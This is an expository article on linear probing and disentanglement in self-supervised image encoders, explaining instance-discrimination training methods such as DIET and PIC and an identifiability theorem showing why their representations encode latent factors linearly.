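# Linear decoding of concepts from self-supervised image representations, and what it shows about disentanglement

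## Representations, linear probes and disentanglement

An image encoder is a neural network f that turns an image x into a vector f(x), a list of numbers called the image's representation. The vector usually has far fewer values than the image. For example, DINOv3-B/16, a widely used encoder from Meta, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel colour image from about 150,000 values to 768. Each layer of the network produces its own vector, so a statement about "the representation" is ambiguous unless it specifies the layer.

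*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes the goal of learning a representation as making useful information easier to extract when someone later builds a classifier or other predictor. For a long time, the usual way to get a good encoder was supervised training, in which people label each image and the network learns to predict the labels. Self-supervised training instead uses a task made from the images alone, such as recognising every training image as a class of its own. The network gets no labels for objects or their sizes, yet after training, a very simple classifier working on f(x) can often name the object or tell its size or texture. Working out what this shows about the encoder is harder than it looks.

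### Latent factors and named concepts

Theories of representation learning begin with an assumption about how images are generated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a hidden vector z is first drawn at random, and an image x is then drawn from a distribution that depends on z. The entries of z are the latent factors, such as an object's position or size.

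A computer-drawn picture is literally generated from a known list of latent factors. For *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a set of cartoon scenes from a program with 20 working inputs, which set where four people and two animals stand, which way each person faces and the hue of each person's skin. Nobody has such a list for photographs. Bengio and colleagues mention light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces, and point out that these interact, since one object's shadow can look like the edge of another object. The latent factors of a photograph are therefore part of a model of it, which may be wrong.

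A concept, by contrast, is a property with a human name and labels supplied by people or programs. "Horizontal position" can be both a concept and a latent factor, but many concepts are not factors. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a ripe apple. Biological processes that few onlookers could describe give the apple its appearance. Onlookers call it red, but on this account redness is not one of the causes. Conversely, a factor can lack a matching concept. Some wavelengths of light affect the image, for example, even though a colour-blind observer cannot tell them apart.

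*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) gives a more practical example. Trained annotators described 62,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, using sixteen properties such as pose, texture and "larger". They compared each photograph with three prototypes of its class and marked how it differed. The prototypes were the photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had classified correctly with the most confidence. "Larger" therefore means that the object fills more of the frame than it does in those three photographs. Different prototypes would change some labels for the same image, so a renderer would not take such a variable as an input. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, used these labels as stand-ins for latent factors but acknowledged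 that they are probably not the true ones.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a linear function of some underlying vector Z. An image shows red with intensity b when a particular weighted sum of the entries of Z equals b, and "small dark red object" takes two such equations. Z does not have to be the real mechanism behind the image. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it assumes linearity from the start. Experiments are still needed to find out whether "larger" in ImageNet-X has that form in a given encoder.

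### The linear probe

The usual experiment is a linear probe. A researcher freezes the encoder, multiplies each entry of f(x) by a weight, adds up the results and checks the total against a threshold:

predict "yes" if w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_d f_d(x) + b > 0.

Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled images and score the result on a separate set of images. They do not use the labels to train the encoder.

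Suppose an encoder returns three numbers per picture and the concept is "the animal stands in the right half". A probe has weights 2, 0 and −1 and offset −0.5, and answers "yes" when the total is positive. For a picture with f(x) = (0.9, 3.1, 0.4), the total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the answer is "yes". For a picture with f(x) = (0.2, 7.0, 0.6), the total is −0.7, so the answer is "no". The middle number has weight 0, so it doesn't affect the answer, however much it varies between pictures.

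For a quantity such as position, the weighted sum itself is the estimate, and no threshold is needed. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted the weights to DINOv3-B/16 representations of half of their cartoon images and tested them on the rest. Averaged over all the people and animals, the weighted sums accounted for 88 percent of the variance in position. DINOv3 is self-supervised, so it was trained without position labels.

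The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at different spots. In a ResNet-50 trained on labeled ImageNet images, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block. They described probing as a way to ask whether part of a model holds any information about a given factor. A probe can show that the information is present but not that it is absent, for reasons that become clear once "holds information" is defined precisely.

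### Three claims about a representation

A report that an encoder "represents" a concept can mean any of the following, in order of rising strength.

- The information is present: some decoder, however complicated, predicts the concept from f(x) on new images better than it could without f(x).
- The concept is linearly decodable: a linear probe predicts it on images that played no part in fitting the probe.
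- The representation is disentangled: when one latent factor changes and the others stay fixed, exactly one coordinate of f(x) changes, and it changes in proportion.

If a representation disentangles a fixed set of latent factors, a linear probe can decode each factor by putting all its weight on the one coordinate that encodes it. Any factor that can be linearly decoded must also be present in the representation. However, a factor can be present without being linearly decodable, and factors can be linearly decodable without being disentangled.

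A representation can lack information about a concept entirely. Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariance, which discards some kinds of variation, from disentangling, which keeps the variation and separates its factors. If an encoder returns the same vector for a picture of an animal and its mirror image, no decoder can recover which way the animal faces from that vector.

A representation can contain the information that determines a concept even when a linear probe cannot decode it. For example, suppose each image shows one shape, a circle or a square, in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. The encoder outputs f₁, which is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and f₂, which is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The concept label is the exclusive-or of f₁ and f₂, so it is 1 when the image is red or square but not both.

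| Picture | f₁ | f₂ | Label | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| red square | 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

A decoder that checks whether f₁ and f₂ differ classifies all four pictures correctly, but no linear probe can. Adding the conditions for the red circle and the blue square gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding those for the blue circle and the red square gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four pictures correctly, so it can score 75 percent, against 50 percent for guessing, even when the concept is not linearly decodable.

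If the encoder also returns a third number, f₃ = f₁f₂, which is 1 only for red squares, then f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃ equals the label exactly, and a probe with a threshold of one half makes no mistakes. The third number adds no information, since it can be computed from the other two.

The two-number encoder was also perfectly disentangled with respect to colour and shape. Disentanglement guarantees that the latent factors themselves are easy to decode, but a linear probe can still fail to decode a concept that people define by combining factors.

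The same thing happens in trained networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues that used linear probes to read the board from a network trained on records of Othello games. The probes distinguished black stones from white with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, and the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy. Each labelling is the exclusive-or of the other labelling and whose turn it is.

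Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generalized this gap in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, with a measure that counts only the information a chosen family of predictors can extract. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase through computation, as it did when f₃ was added to the vector. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that when the predictors are linear, a representation may contain a lot of information about a label but little that is usable. Alain and Bengio had made the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw computer code. The code contained more information, but only the photograph would help someone on the savannah in time. This distinction also explains their ResNet-50 result. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information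 about the image, but the probe's error kept falling with depth because the information was in a more usable form.

Factors can be linearly decodable without being disentangled. Let z₁ be an object's horizontal position and z₂ its size, and let the encoder return f₁ = z₁ + z₂ and f₂ = z₁ − z₂. Half the sum of the two coordinates gives the position and half their difference gives the size, so linear probes can recover both perfectly. But enlarging the object changes both coordinates. The encoder has mixed the factors linearly, f(x) = Az for a matrix A, and this does not lower probe accuracy because fitting the probe weights undoes A.

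Self-supervised training does not always prevent a representation from mixing factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method trained only on images can guarantee disentanglement without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two independent factors z₁ and z₂ follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow that same curve. Either pair could have generated the images, and the images alone are not enough to determine which one did.

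Even with labels, separating the factors requires extra conditions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied supervised classifiers and proved that, under their assumptions and with enough dimensions, the best possible encoder recovers the factors relevant to the labels up to linear mixing. To get one factor per coordinate, they had to add further conditions, including non-negative outputs, a preference for small outputs, and exactly as many coordinates as factors. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) measured concepts such as gender and profession in trained models and found that how well a subspace captures a concept does not predict how much it interferes with other concepts.

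Authors use "disentangled" differently, and Locatello and colleagues noted that no formal definition was generally accepted. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) applied the word to any representation from which a simple transformation, ideally one that uses only a few coordinates, recovers the factors. That is close to what linear decodability means today. Marconato and colleagues require each coordinate to carry information about at most one factor, in any form. Under their definition, a coordinate can scramble its factor's values, so a linear probe could fail on a representation that counts as disentangled. The third test above excludes such scrambling because it requires proportionality.

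### What a successful probe is evidence of

If a linear probe can read a concept from an encoder trained without labels, then information about that concept is present and linearly decodable in the encoder's representations of the images tested. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept, and the Othello result supports their argument.

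A linear probe is expected to succeed on the classes a supervised network was trained on because, as Alain and Bengio observed, the training loss directly trains the last layer to make them linearly separable. An encoder that never received the labels needs another explanation for its success. The training task is the obvious candidate, but not the only one. When Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

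A successful linear probe also does not show how much of the representation's variation the concept accounts for. Kutluozen and colleagues describe two very different encoders that would both pass the test. In the first, the main directions in which f(x) varies follow the probed factors. In the second, f(x) is a rich, entangled expansion of the image, and those factors account for a small share of the variation. The probe would still succeed on the second encoder because, with enough features to combine, it could decode almost any smooth property.

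## Training an encoder to recognise each image as its own class

Parametric instance discrimination, a form of self-supervised training, uses each image's position in the dataset as its label. The first image is the only member of class 1, the second is the only member of class 2, and so on up to class N, where N is the number of training images. The classifier for these classes has no use after training, so researchers discard it and keep the encoder.

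*Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (Balestriero, 2023) introduces the simplest form of the method, DIET (Datum IndEx as Target). It trains an encoder f and a linear classification head. The head has one weight vector w_j for each training image, and each vector has the same dimension as the encoder's output.

### One training step

For image number i, a training step goes like this:

1. The program applies a random augmentation t to the image, such as a crop, a flip or a colour shift. The target is still i.
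2. The encoder turns the altered image into a vector z = f(t(x_i)).
3. The head takes the inner product of z with all N weight vectors. The N results are called logits.
4. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, with P_j = exp(w_j·z) / (exp(w_1·z) + … + exp(w_N·z)).
5. The cross-entropy loss is −log P_i, which is small when the head gives the right image a high probability.
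6. The optimiser changes the encoder and the weight vectors slightly to lower the loss.

As a single formula, the DIET loss for one image is

L = −log [ exp(w_i·f(t(x_i))) / Σ_j exp(w_j·f(t(x_i))) ].

The program processes images in batches (usually of 256 in Balestriero's experiments) and averages the losses in each batch. One pass through the dataset is an epoch.

Cao, Yu and Wu (2022), in *Training Vision Transformers with Only 2040 Images*, worked out how step 6 changes the weight vectors and the representation z. Ignoring the step size, the correct image's weight vector w_i moves by (1 − P_i)z, towards z, while every other weight vector w_j moves by −P_j z, away from z. The loss also pushes z in the direction w_i − Σ_j P_j w_j, towards the correct image's weight vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors.

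### A dataset of four photographs

Suppose the dataset consists of a leopard, a jaguar, a bookcase and a wardrobe, and the encoder returns two numbers for each:

- leopard (1, 0.5)
- jaguar (1, −0.5)
- bookcase (−1, 0.5)
- wardrobe (−1, −0.5)

To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out augmentation, hold the encoder fixed for now and start all four weight vectors at zero. Every logit is then 0, so every probability is 1/4 and the loss for each photograph is log 4, or about 1.39.

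Now apply the updates from all four photographs together, with a step size of 1. The leopard's weight vector gains three quarters of the leopard's representation and loses a quarter of each of the others:

0.75(1, 0.5) − 0.25(1, −0.5) − 0.25(−1, 0.5) − 0.25(−1, −0.5) = (1, 0.5).

That is the leopard's own representation, and the other three images get theirs in the same way. In general, the first update gives each image its representation minus the dataset average, which is zero here. When the leopard comes up again, the head computes the following.

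| Weight vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leopard (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 3.49 | 0.548 | +0.452z |
| jaguar (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.333 | −0.333z |
| bookcase (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 | 0.47 | 0.074 | −0.074z |
| wardrobe (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 | 0.29 | 0.045 | −0.045z |

The loss has fallen to −log 0.548, about 0.60. Most of the remaining loss comes from the probability assigned to the jaguar, since the head now assigns almost no probability to the furniture. If the encoder can now change, the loss pushes the leopard's representation in the direction (0.24, 0.38). The push is larger on the second coordinate, the only one that separates the leopard from the jaguar.

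### Why images that look alike get similar weight vectors

No label in this example links the leopard to the jaguar, but the inner product of their weight vectors is 0.75, compared with −0.75 for the leopard and the bookcase. Each weight vector is built mainly from the representations of its own image, so images that the encoder places close together also have weight vectors that are close together.

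An encoder places some similar images together even before training. In *Train a One-Million-Way Instance Classifier for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-50 with random weights to find each ImageNet photograph's nearest neighbour. The neighbour belonged to the same class 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

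But the loss also falls when the encoder tells the leopard from the jaguar, so it is less obvious why the similarity survives training. In the extreme case, the encoder gives two photographs, a and b, the same vector z. A training step on a moves w_a towards z and w_b away from it, and a step on b does the reverse. Together the two steps change w_a − w_b by −2(P_a − P_b)z, which reduces any gap between the two probabilities. Training settles with both photographs at the same probability, which is at most 1/2, so the loss on each cannot fall below log 2.

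If the photographs are similar but not identical, the encoder can lower the loss by amplifying small differences between them. Augmentation makes this harder, because a random crop may leave out the part that differs. A patch of spotted fur could come from either cat, so the average loss is lowest when the head splits the probability between them.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, started from a related observation about supervised networks. A trained classifier shown a leopard gives "jaguar" a much higher score than "bookcase", although both answers are equally wrong according to the labels. They reasoned that the same effect should appear if each image were its own class. After training a network this way, they looked up the ten nearest neighbours of various test photographs. In the worst cases, none of the ten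 shared the photograph's class, but they still looked like it. The training captures visual similarity, which often but not always matches the categories people use.

Wu and colleagues' method had no learned weight vectors, so this evidence concerns only representations. Liu and colleagues provide some support for the weight vectors, which they compared with one another to find the images most easily confused with each training image. They used weight vectors because representations were less stable during training. *DIETing* (Juhos, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) tested DIET on synthetic clustered data and found that DIET recovered the cluster centres even more robustly than the latent factors. The theorem behind that result is part of the theory of linear decodability.

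### Exemplar-CNN

The idea goes back to Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*. They cut 32-by-32-pixel patches from unlabelled photographs, favouring areas with strong edges, and made 100 to 150 altered copies of each by shifting, scaling and rotating it and changing its contrast and colour. Each patch and its copies formed a "surrogate class". They then trained a small convolutional network to tell 8,000 or 16,000 of these classes apart.

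They also showed algebraically that this loss has two parts. One is the loss for classifying each patch from the average representation of its copies. The other is never negative and reaches zero when all copies of a patch produce the same logits. A single classification task therefore trains the network both to separate patches and to ignore the alterations.

With a small network, accuracy on later tasks rose until there were about 8,000 surrogate classes, then levelled off or fell. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to larger samples containing more nearly identical patches, which no network can separate. Error on the surrogate task did climb steeply as they added classes. To address this, they grouped similar images into 6,510 clusters of about ten and treated each cluster as a class, which raised accuracy on one benchmark by up to 2.4 percentage points. Bulat, Sánchez-Lozano and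 Tzimiropoulos (2021), in *Improving memory banks for unsupervised learning*, later handled near-duplicates similarly, by gradually merging them during training.

### Two obstacles at the scale of ImageNet

Dosovitskiy and colleagues could limit the number of classes by choosing how many patches to use. Giving every ImageNet photograph its own class requires 1.28 million weight vectors. A ResNet-50 encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, so the classification head would need about 2.6 billion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as the encoder. At four bytes each, these weights take up more than 10 gigabytes, not counting the gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

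The other obstacle is that in instance discrimination each class's weight vector gets only one example of its class per epoch, compared with about 1,280 for an average class in supervised ImageNet training. Until that example appears again, the other images push the vector away by P_j z, but P_j is usually close to zero, so the vector hardly moves. The encoder then spends much of its early training adjusting to poorly trained weight vectors.

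Wu and colleagues replaced the learned weight vectors w_j with a "memory bank" holding the latest representation of every training image, scaled to length 1. After each step, the program overwrites the entry for the current image, so the bank needs no gradients. With 128 numbers per image, the bank for all of ImageNet takes about 600 megabytes. A more principled reason for the change was that a learned weight vector is only meaningful for its own training image, whereas distances between representations also apply to new images.

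Computing 1.28 million inner products at every step was still too slow, so they approximated the softmax with noise-contrastive estimation, in which the program only has to tell the right image from 4,096 others drawn at random from the bank. Training also oscillated because each image came up only once per epoch, so they steadied it with a penalty on the distance between an image's new representation and its stored one.

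CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small training images, so it was practical to run both versions in full. A linear classifier reached 75.4 percent accuracy on representations trained with stored vectors and 60.3 percent on those trained with learned weight vectors. This seemed to establish that stored vectors work better.

### The return of learned weight vectors

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*, argued that learned weights had done badly because of poor settings. Their method, PIC, puts a small projection head between the encoder and the weight vectors, uses stronger augmentation and replaces the inner product with a cosine:

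logit_j = cos(w_j, z) / τ, with τ = 0.2.

In the ordinary softmax, a network that already ranks the right image first can keep lowering the loss by making its vectors longer. Using the cosine prevents this because it depends only on the vectors' direction. The change improved the result of their ImageNet test by about 20 percentage points. Wu and colleagues had also scaled their stored vectors to length 1, which may explain part of the advantage they found on CIFAR-10.

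PIC replaces the usual epoch with a sliding window so that images recur more often. It shuffles and trains on a window of 131,072 images, moves the window along by 16,384, and repeats. Each image therefore appears in eight consecutive windows, at intervals about a tenth as long as with ordinary epochs, and then does not appear again for a long time. The schedule improved results by 7.1 percentage points after 50 epochs, but by only 0.4 after 1,600.

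A weight vector can still hold useful information about its image even when the image has not appeared for a long time. Cao, Xie and colleagues tested this by resetting the weight vectors of long-absent images to random values. The reset made little difference early in training, but later it made the loss much worse.

PIC also reduces computation by including only the 65,536 most recently seen images in the softmax, about 5 percent of ImageNet. The optimiser moves a weight vector even when its gradient is zero, because momentum continues the previous movement and weight decay shrinks the vector at every step. Skipping these updates for excluded images lowers accuracy, but the updates follow a fixed rule, so PIC can calculate them later. When an image returns after t′ steps, PIC brings its weight vector and momentum up to date in one operation by applying the t′-th power of a 2 by 2 matrix.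 GPU memory fell from 8,690 to 5,460 mebibytes, with no loss of accuracy compared with using all the images.

Liu and colleagues kept every image in the softmax and divided the weight vectors among many GPUs. Each GPU computes the logits for its own share, and the GPUs add up their parts of the denominator. On 64 GPUs this allowed up to 30 million classes, enough for the 14.2 million images of the larger ImageNet-21K. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with every image in the softmax and 65.5 percent with a sample of 65,536. This conflicts with the PIC result, although PIC's correction for absent images may explain the difference.

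They also found a way to initialise the weight vectors that takes little compute. Before training, they ran every image through the untrained network and copied each representation into the head as that image's weight vector. The four-photograph example reached the same state after its first update. The benefit was large after 10 epochs of training but had nearly vanished by 400.

### DIET and label smoothing

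DIET removes most of these components. It has no projection head, cosine similarity, sliding window or sampling, and switching an existing supervised training program to it takes a few lines of code. PIC and Liu and colleagues had already treated every image in ImageNet as its own class with a learned head, but with more components. Balestriero wrote that he could find no earlier method that did this for every image in a dataset.

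*Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* (Ibrahim, Klindt and Balestriero, 2024) gives two reasons for designing DIET with so few parts. Theoretical studies often leave out projection heads and similar additions, so their results may not apply to the methods people use. Every addition also brings settings to tune for each new kind of data. DIET is convenient for probing too, because researchers probe the same layer that the loss trains directly.

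The main setting Balestriero tuned was label smoothing, which he set to 0.8. Ordinarily the target is a probability of 1 for the correct image and 0 for the rest. Smoothing leaves 0.2 on the correct image and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over all N images. In a dataset of 50,000 images, each incorrect image has a target of 0.000016. Supervised training typically uses a much smaller value, near 0.1. Without smoothing, DIET often took more epochs to converge than other self-supervised methods, and large smoothing values sped up convergence considerably.

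It is not entirely clear why label smoothing helps. Cao, Yu and Wu, who used a value of 0.1, argued that it helps when training visits each image rarely, because it gives every weight vector a nonzero target at every step. There is reason to doubt this, because the nonzero target adds the same pull to all N weight vectors, and adding the same vector to all of them leaves every softmax probability unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the extra pull therefore has no effect on the predictions. It might have one under AdamW, which Balestriero used, because AdamW rescales each update.

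Without label smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows. With 50,000 images and a smoothing value of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the correct image's logit is about 9.4 above the others, and it rises beyond that point. Training therefore does less to separate images that the head can already tell apart.

Cao, Yu and Wu also used CutMix to compensate for how rarely training visits each image. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and splits the target between their two classes. With an even split and a smoothing value of 0.1, each of the two classes has a target of about 0.45. Each step then strongly updates two weight vectors, in directions that differ from the updates to the other weight vectors.

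DIET's simplicity brings back the memory problem. Balestriero could not fit the head for all of ImageNet on his hardware, so he trained on 400,000 of its images, and the results fell well short of standard methods. *Occam's Razor for SSL* (Gan, Reizinger and colleagues, 2025) showed that DIET also has a memory-efficient implementation, but reported competitive results on small datasets only. It also connected DIET to spectral contrastive learning, a method that compares pairs of images. The connection holds in the "lazy" regime, where the network's weights stay close to their starting values, and led to practical advice on normalising the representations.

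### Comparison with contrastive pairs

Most self-supervised methods in this family work with pairs. SimCLR, a widely used method from 2020, makes two augmented views of every image in a batch. For each view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same image from all the other views in the batch. In a batch of 256 images, each view has one correct match and 510 wrong ones.

Cao, Yu and Wu showed that the instance discrimination loss becomes nearly identical to the contrastive loss if every weight vector w_j equals the current representation of image j. The differences come from how each method obtains its comparison vectors. SimCLR computes them afresh for each batch, so it doesn't store them between steps but needs large batches to have enough other images to compare against. Parametric instance discrimination stores one vector for every image in the dataset and can compare each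 image with all of them, whatever the batch size. Balestriero found that DIET's accuracy on a small version of ImageNet changed little between batch sizes of 32 and 2,048.

Training on pairs can also let a network match two views without using what the images show. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each image's values using averages over the batch. Two views processed together can carry traces of the same averages, and the network may match them by those traces. SimCLR prevents this by computing the averages across all GPUs. PIC and DIET use only one view of each image per step, so there is no pair to match.

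It is less clear whether parametric methods need a projection head. SimCLR depends heavily on one. Cao, Yu and Wu found it unnecessary for instance discrimination on small datasets because, they argued, the learned weight vectors can absorb whatever is specific to the training task. But when Liu and colleagues removed the projection head from their ImageNet system, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 58.6 percent. DIET's lack of a projection head may therefore reduce its accuracy more on large datasets than on small ones.

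### IConE

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *IConE*, kept one learned vector per image but dropped the softmax. They objected that DIET's loss doesn't compare two views of an image directly, since the views only share a label, and that the spacing between different images is a by-product of competition within the softmax.

IConE handles each of these with its own term. One term pulls two views of an image together, and another pulls each view towards the image's learned vector, called its anchor. The last term applies only to the anchors and pushes them apart by adding a penalty of cos(e_i, e_j)² for every pair of anchors e_i and e_j with a positive cosine. The encoder is therefore only pulled towards targets, and the separation between anchors is all that keeps the images from collapsing onto one point. Since the penalty covers the whole dataset at every step, training works even with one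 image per batch.

Training with small batches is useful for medical scans, where a single 3D image can fill a GPU's memory. On small biomedical datasets, with 500 to 5,000 images in the 2D tests, IConE's accuracy barely changed between batch sizes of 1 and 64 and was higher than DIET's at every size. On the 2D images, VICReg, a method based on batch statistics, did better than IConE at batch sizes of 16 and above. Almpanakis and Kreshuk accept that standard methods may also do better wherever very large batches are practical.

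The penalty does not depend on whether two images look alike, so any similarity between anchors has to come from the pull of the views. It also compares every anchor with every other. For 5,000 images that is 25 million comparisons per step, which takes little computation next to running the encoder, but for ImageNet it would be about 1.6 trillion. For datasets that large, Almpanakis and Kreshuk suggest replacing the penalty with one on the variances and covariances of the anchors' coordinates, which requires computation that grows only in proportion to the number of images.

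## Why this training can make latent factors linearly decodable

The instance discrimination loss depends only on how well the head recognises each training image. It has no term for latent factors such as position or size, so it is not obvious why a linear probe should find them afterwards. Reizinger and colleagues offered a possible explanation at ICLR 2025. They proved that, if a particular process generates the images, any encoder that reaches the lowest possible DIET loss outputs a linear function of the latent factors. Researchers call this identifiability up to a linear map. A linear probe could then recover every factor exactly, although each coordinate of the representation might still mix several of them.

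### The assumed process

From here on, z stands for an image's latent factors, and the encoder's output is always written f(x). Reizinger and colleagues assume that z is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, which makes it a point on a sphere. With d = 3, that is a point on the surface of a globe. An image then comes about as follows:

1. One of the N instance labels comes up, each with the same probability. Every label i belongs to exactly one class c, such as "leopard".
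2. Each class has a fixed point v_c on the sphere, its class vector. The latent vector z falls at random around v_c, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z).
3. A generator g turns z into an image, x = g(z).

The density in step 2 is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere. It peaks at the class vector and falls off equally in every direction, at a rate set by the concentration κ. At κ = 0 the latents cover the sphere evenly. In five dimensions they typically lie about 36 degrees from the class vector when κ is 10, and about 16 degrees when κ is 50. This single distribution has to account for both the differences between images of a class and the changes augmentation makes to each image.

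The differences between the class vectors must span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes. If every class vector had the same value in the coordinate for size, for example, knowing an object's size would not help predict the image's label, and an encoder could ignore size without increasing the loss. Zhou and Klindt likewise found that, for supervised classifiers, the best encoder can treat factors irrelevant to the labels in a nonlinear or arbitrary way.

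The generator must be continuous and also injective, meaning that two different latent vectors never produce the same image. It can otherwise be as complicated as a renderer with shadows and reflections. But injectivity fails when one object hides another, because moving the hidden object changes a latent factor without changing the picture, so no encoder could recover its position.

### What the theorem guarantees

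The loss in the theorem is the DIET loss with one extra learned number, the temperature β, which multiplies all the logits. The exact guarantee depends on whether training forces the representation or the weight vectors to have length 1. In the table, O is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and A is any invertible matrix.

| What has length 1 | Representation f(g(z)) | Weight vector of an image in class c |
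|---|---|---|
| both | Oz | Ov_c |
| representation only | Oz | (κ/β)Ov_c plus a constant vector |
| weight vectors only | (κ/β)Oz | Ov_c |
| neither | Az | a linear map of v_c plus a constant vector |

Balestriero's original DIET has no length constraints, so the last row applies. The case with unit-length weight vectors and free representations needs an extra condition, which holds for almost any placement of the class vectors when there are at least 2d classes.

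The difference between O and A matters when measuring distances between representations. The rotation O preserves the angles and, up to one overall scale, the distances between images' latent factors, whereas A can stretch some factors and shrink others. Like any linear mixing, this stretching makes no difference to a linear probe.

In all four cases, every image of a class ends up with the same weight vector. In the four-photograph example, the weight vectors of the leopard and the jaguar became similar during training. Under the theorem's assumptions, two leopard photographs would have identical weight vectors.

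### Why the best encoder is linear

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For the patch of spotted fur that could come from either cat, the best prediction gives each cat its true probability. At the optimum, the head's softmax output for an image g(z) therefore equals the true probability of each label given z. Because g never maps two latent vectors to the same image, a flexible enough encoder can achieve this whatever form g takes.

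Now take two labels, i and k, and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. In the head's prediction, the softmax denominators cancel and leave exp(β(w_i − w_k)·f(g(z))). For the true probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two densities, because all labels are equally common. That ratio is exp(κ(v_i − v_k)·z), where v_i is the class vector for image i. Taking logarithms of both gives

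β(w_i − w_k)·f(g(z)) = κ(v_i − v_k)·z.

The rest of the theorem follows from this equation. The left side is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, and the right side is a weighted sum of the latent factors. The complicated generator appears only inside f(g(z)). Every pair of labels gives one such equation, and d independent equations are enough to solve for f(g(z)), which equals a matrix times z. The weight differences on the left must span all d dimensions, since otherwise they could not match d independent quantities on the right. If i and k belong to the same class, the right side is zero for every z, so w_i and w_k must be equal.

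Here is a small case with two latent factors and three classes, whose class vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Let κ be 2 and β be 1. Suppose training ends with weight vectors for which w_1 − w_3 = (2, 2) and w_2 − w_3 = (0, 2). The equations are then

2f₁ + 2f₂ = 4z₁ and 2f₂ = 2z₁ + 2z₂,

so f₂ = z₁ + z₂ and f₁ = z₁ − z₂. Apart from the order of the coordinates, this is the same mixture as in the earlier example with an object's position and size. Different final weight vectors would give a different mixture, but always a linear one.

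The proof relies on the probabilities given to the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues had noticed that a classifier shown a leopard scores "jaguar" well above "bookcase". In the equation, the ratio between the probabilities of the leopard's label and the jaguar's shows where an image lies along the direction between their class vectors. The encoder has to get these ratios right for every pair of labels, and because the head can only take weighted sums, the encoder can do so only by representing the latent factors linearly.

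### Agreement between encoders

Half of this argument needs no assumptions about latent factors. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) compares two trained models that give identical probabilities to every answer for every input. Taking the logarithms of ratios between these probabilities, as before, shows that the differences between logits must also agree. If the weight vectors are varied enough, one model's representation is therefore an invertible matrix times the other's. This variety requires at least one more class than the representation has dimensions. In instance discrimination, 50,000 training images supply 50,000 classes, while a 512-dimensional representation needs only 513.

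If two such encoders are related by f′(x) = Af(x), any linear probe on f′ has a counterpart on f that gives the same outputs, so a concept is linearly decodable from both or from neither. A probe result would then reflect the data and the training task rather than chance differences between training runs.

Real encoders only approach this. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top patch of an image to its bottom patch, then measured how well the best linear maps could align each pair of representations. The alignment improved as training progressed, with more training images, and with wider networks (from 64 to 8,192 hidden units). In four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the representations just before the final linear layer were much more closely aligned than those from earlier layers. The theorem predicts this pattern because it covers only that last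 representation.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which is agreement between training runs, from structural identifiability, which is a match with the true latent factors. Roeder and colleagues proved the statistical kind, but two encoders could agree perfectly while both output a tangled function of the factors. Structural identifiability requires assumptions about how the images arose, which are much harder to check.

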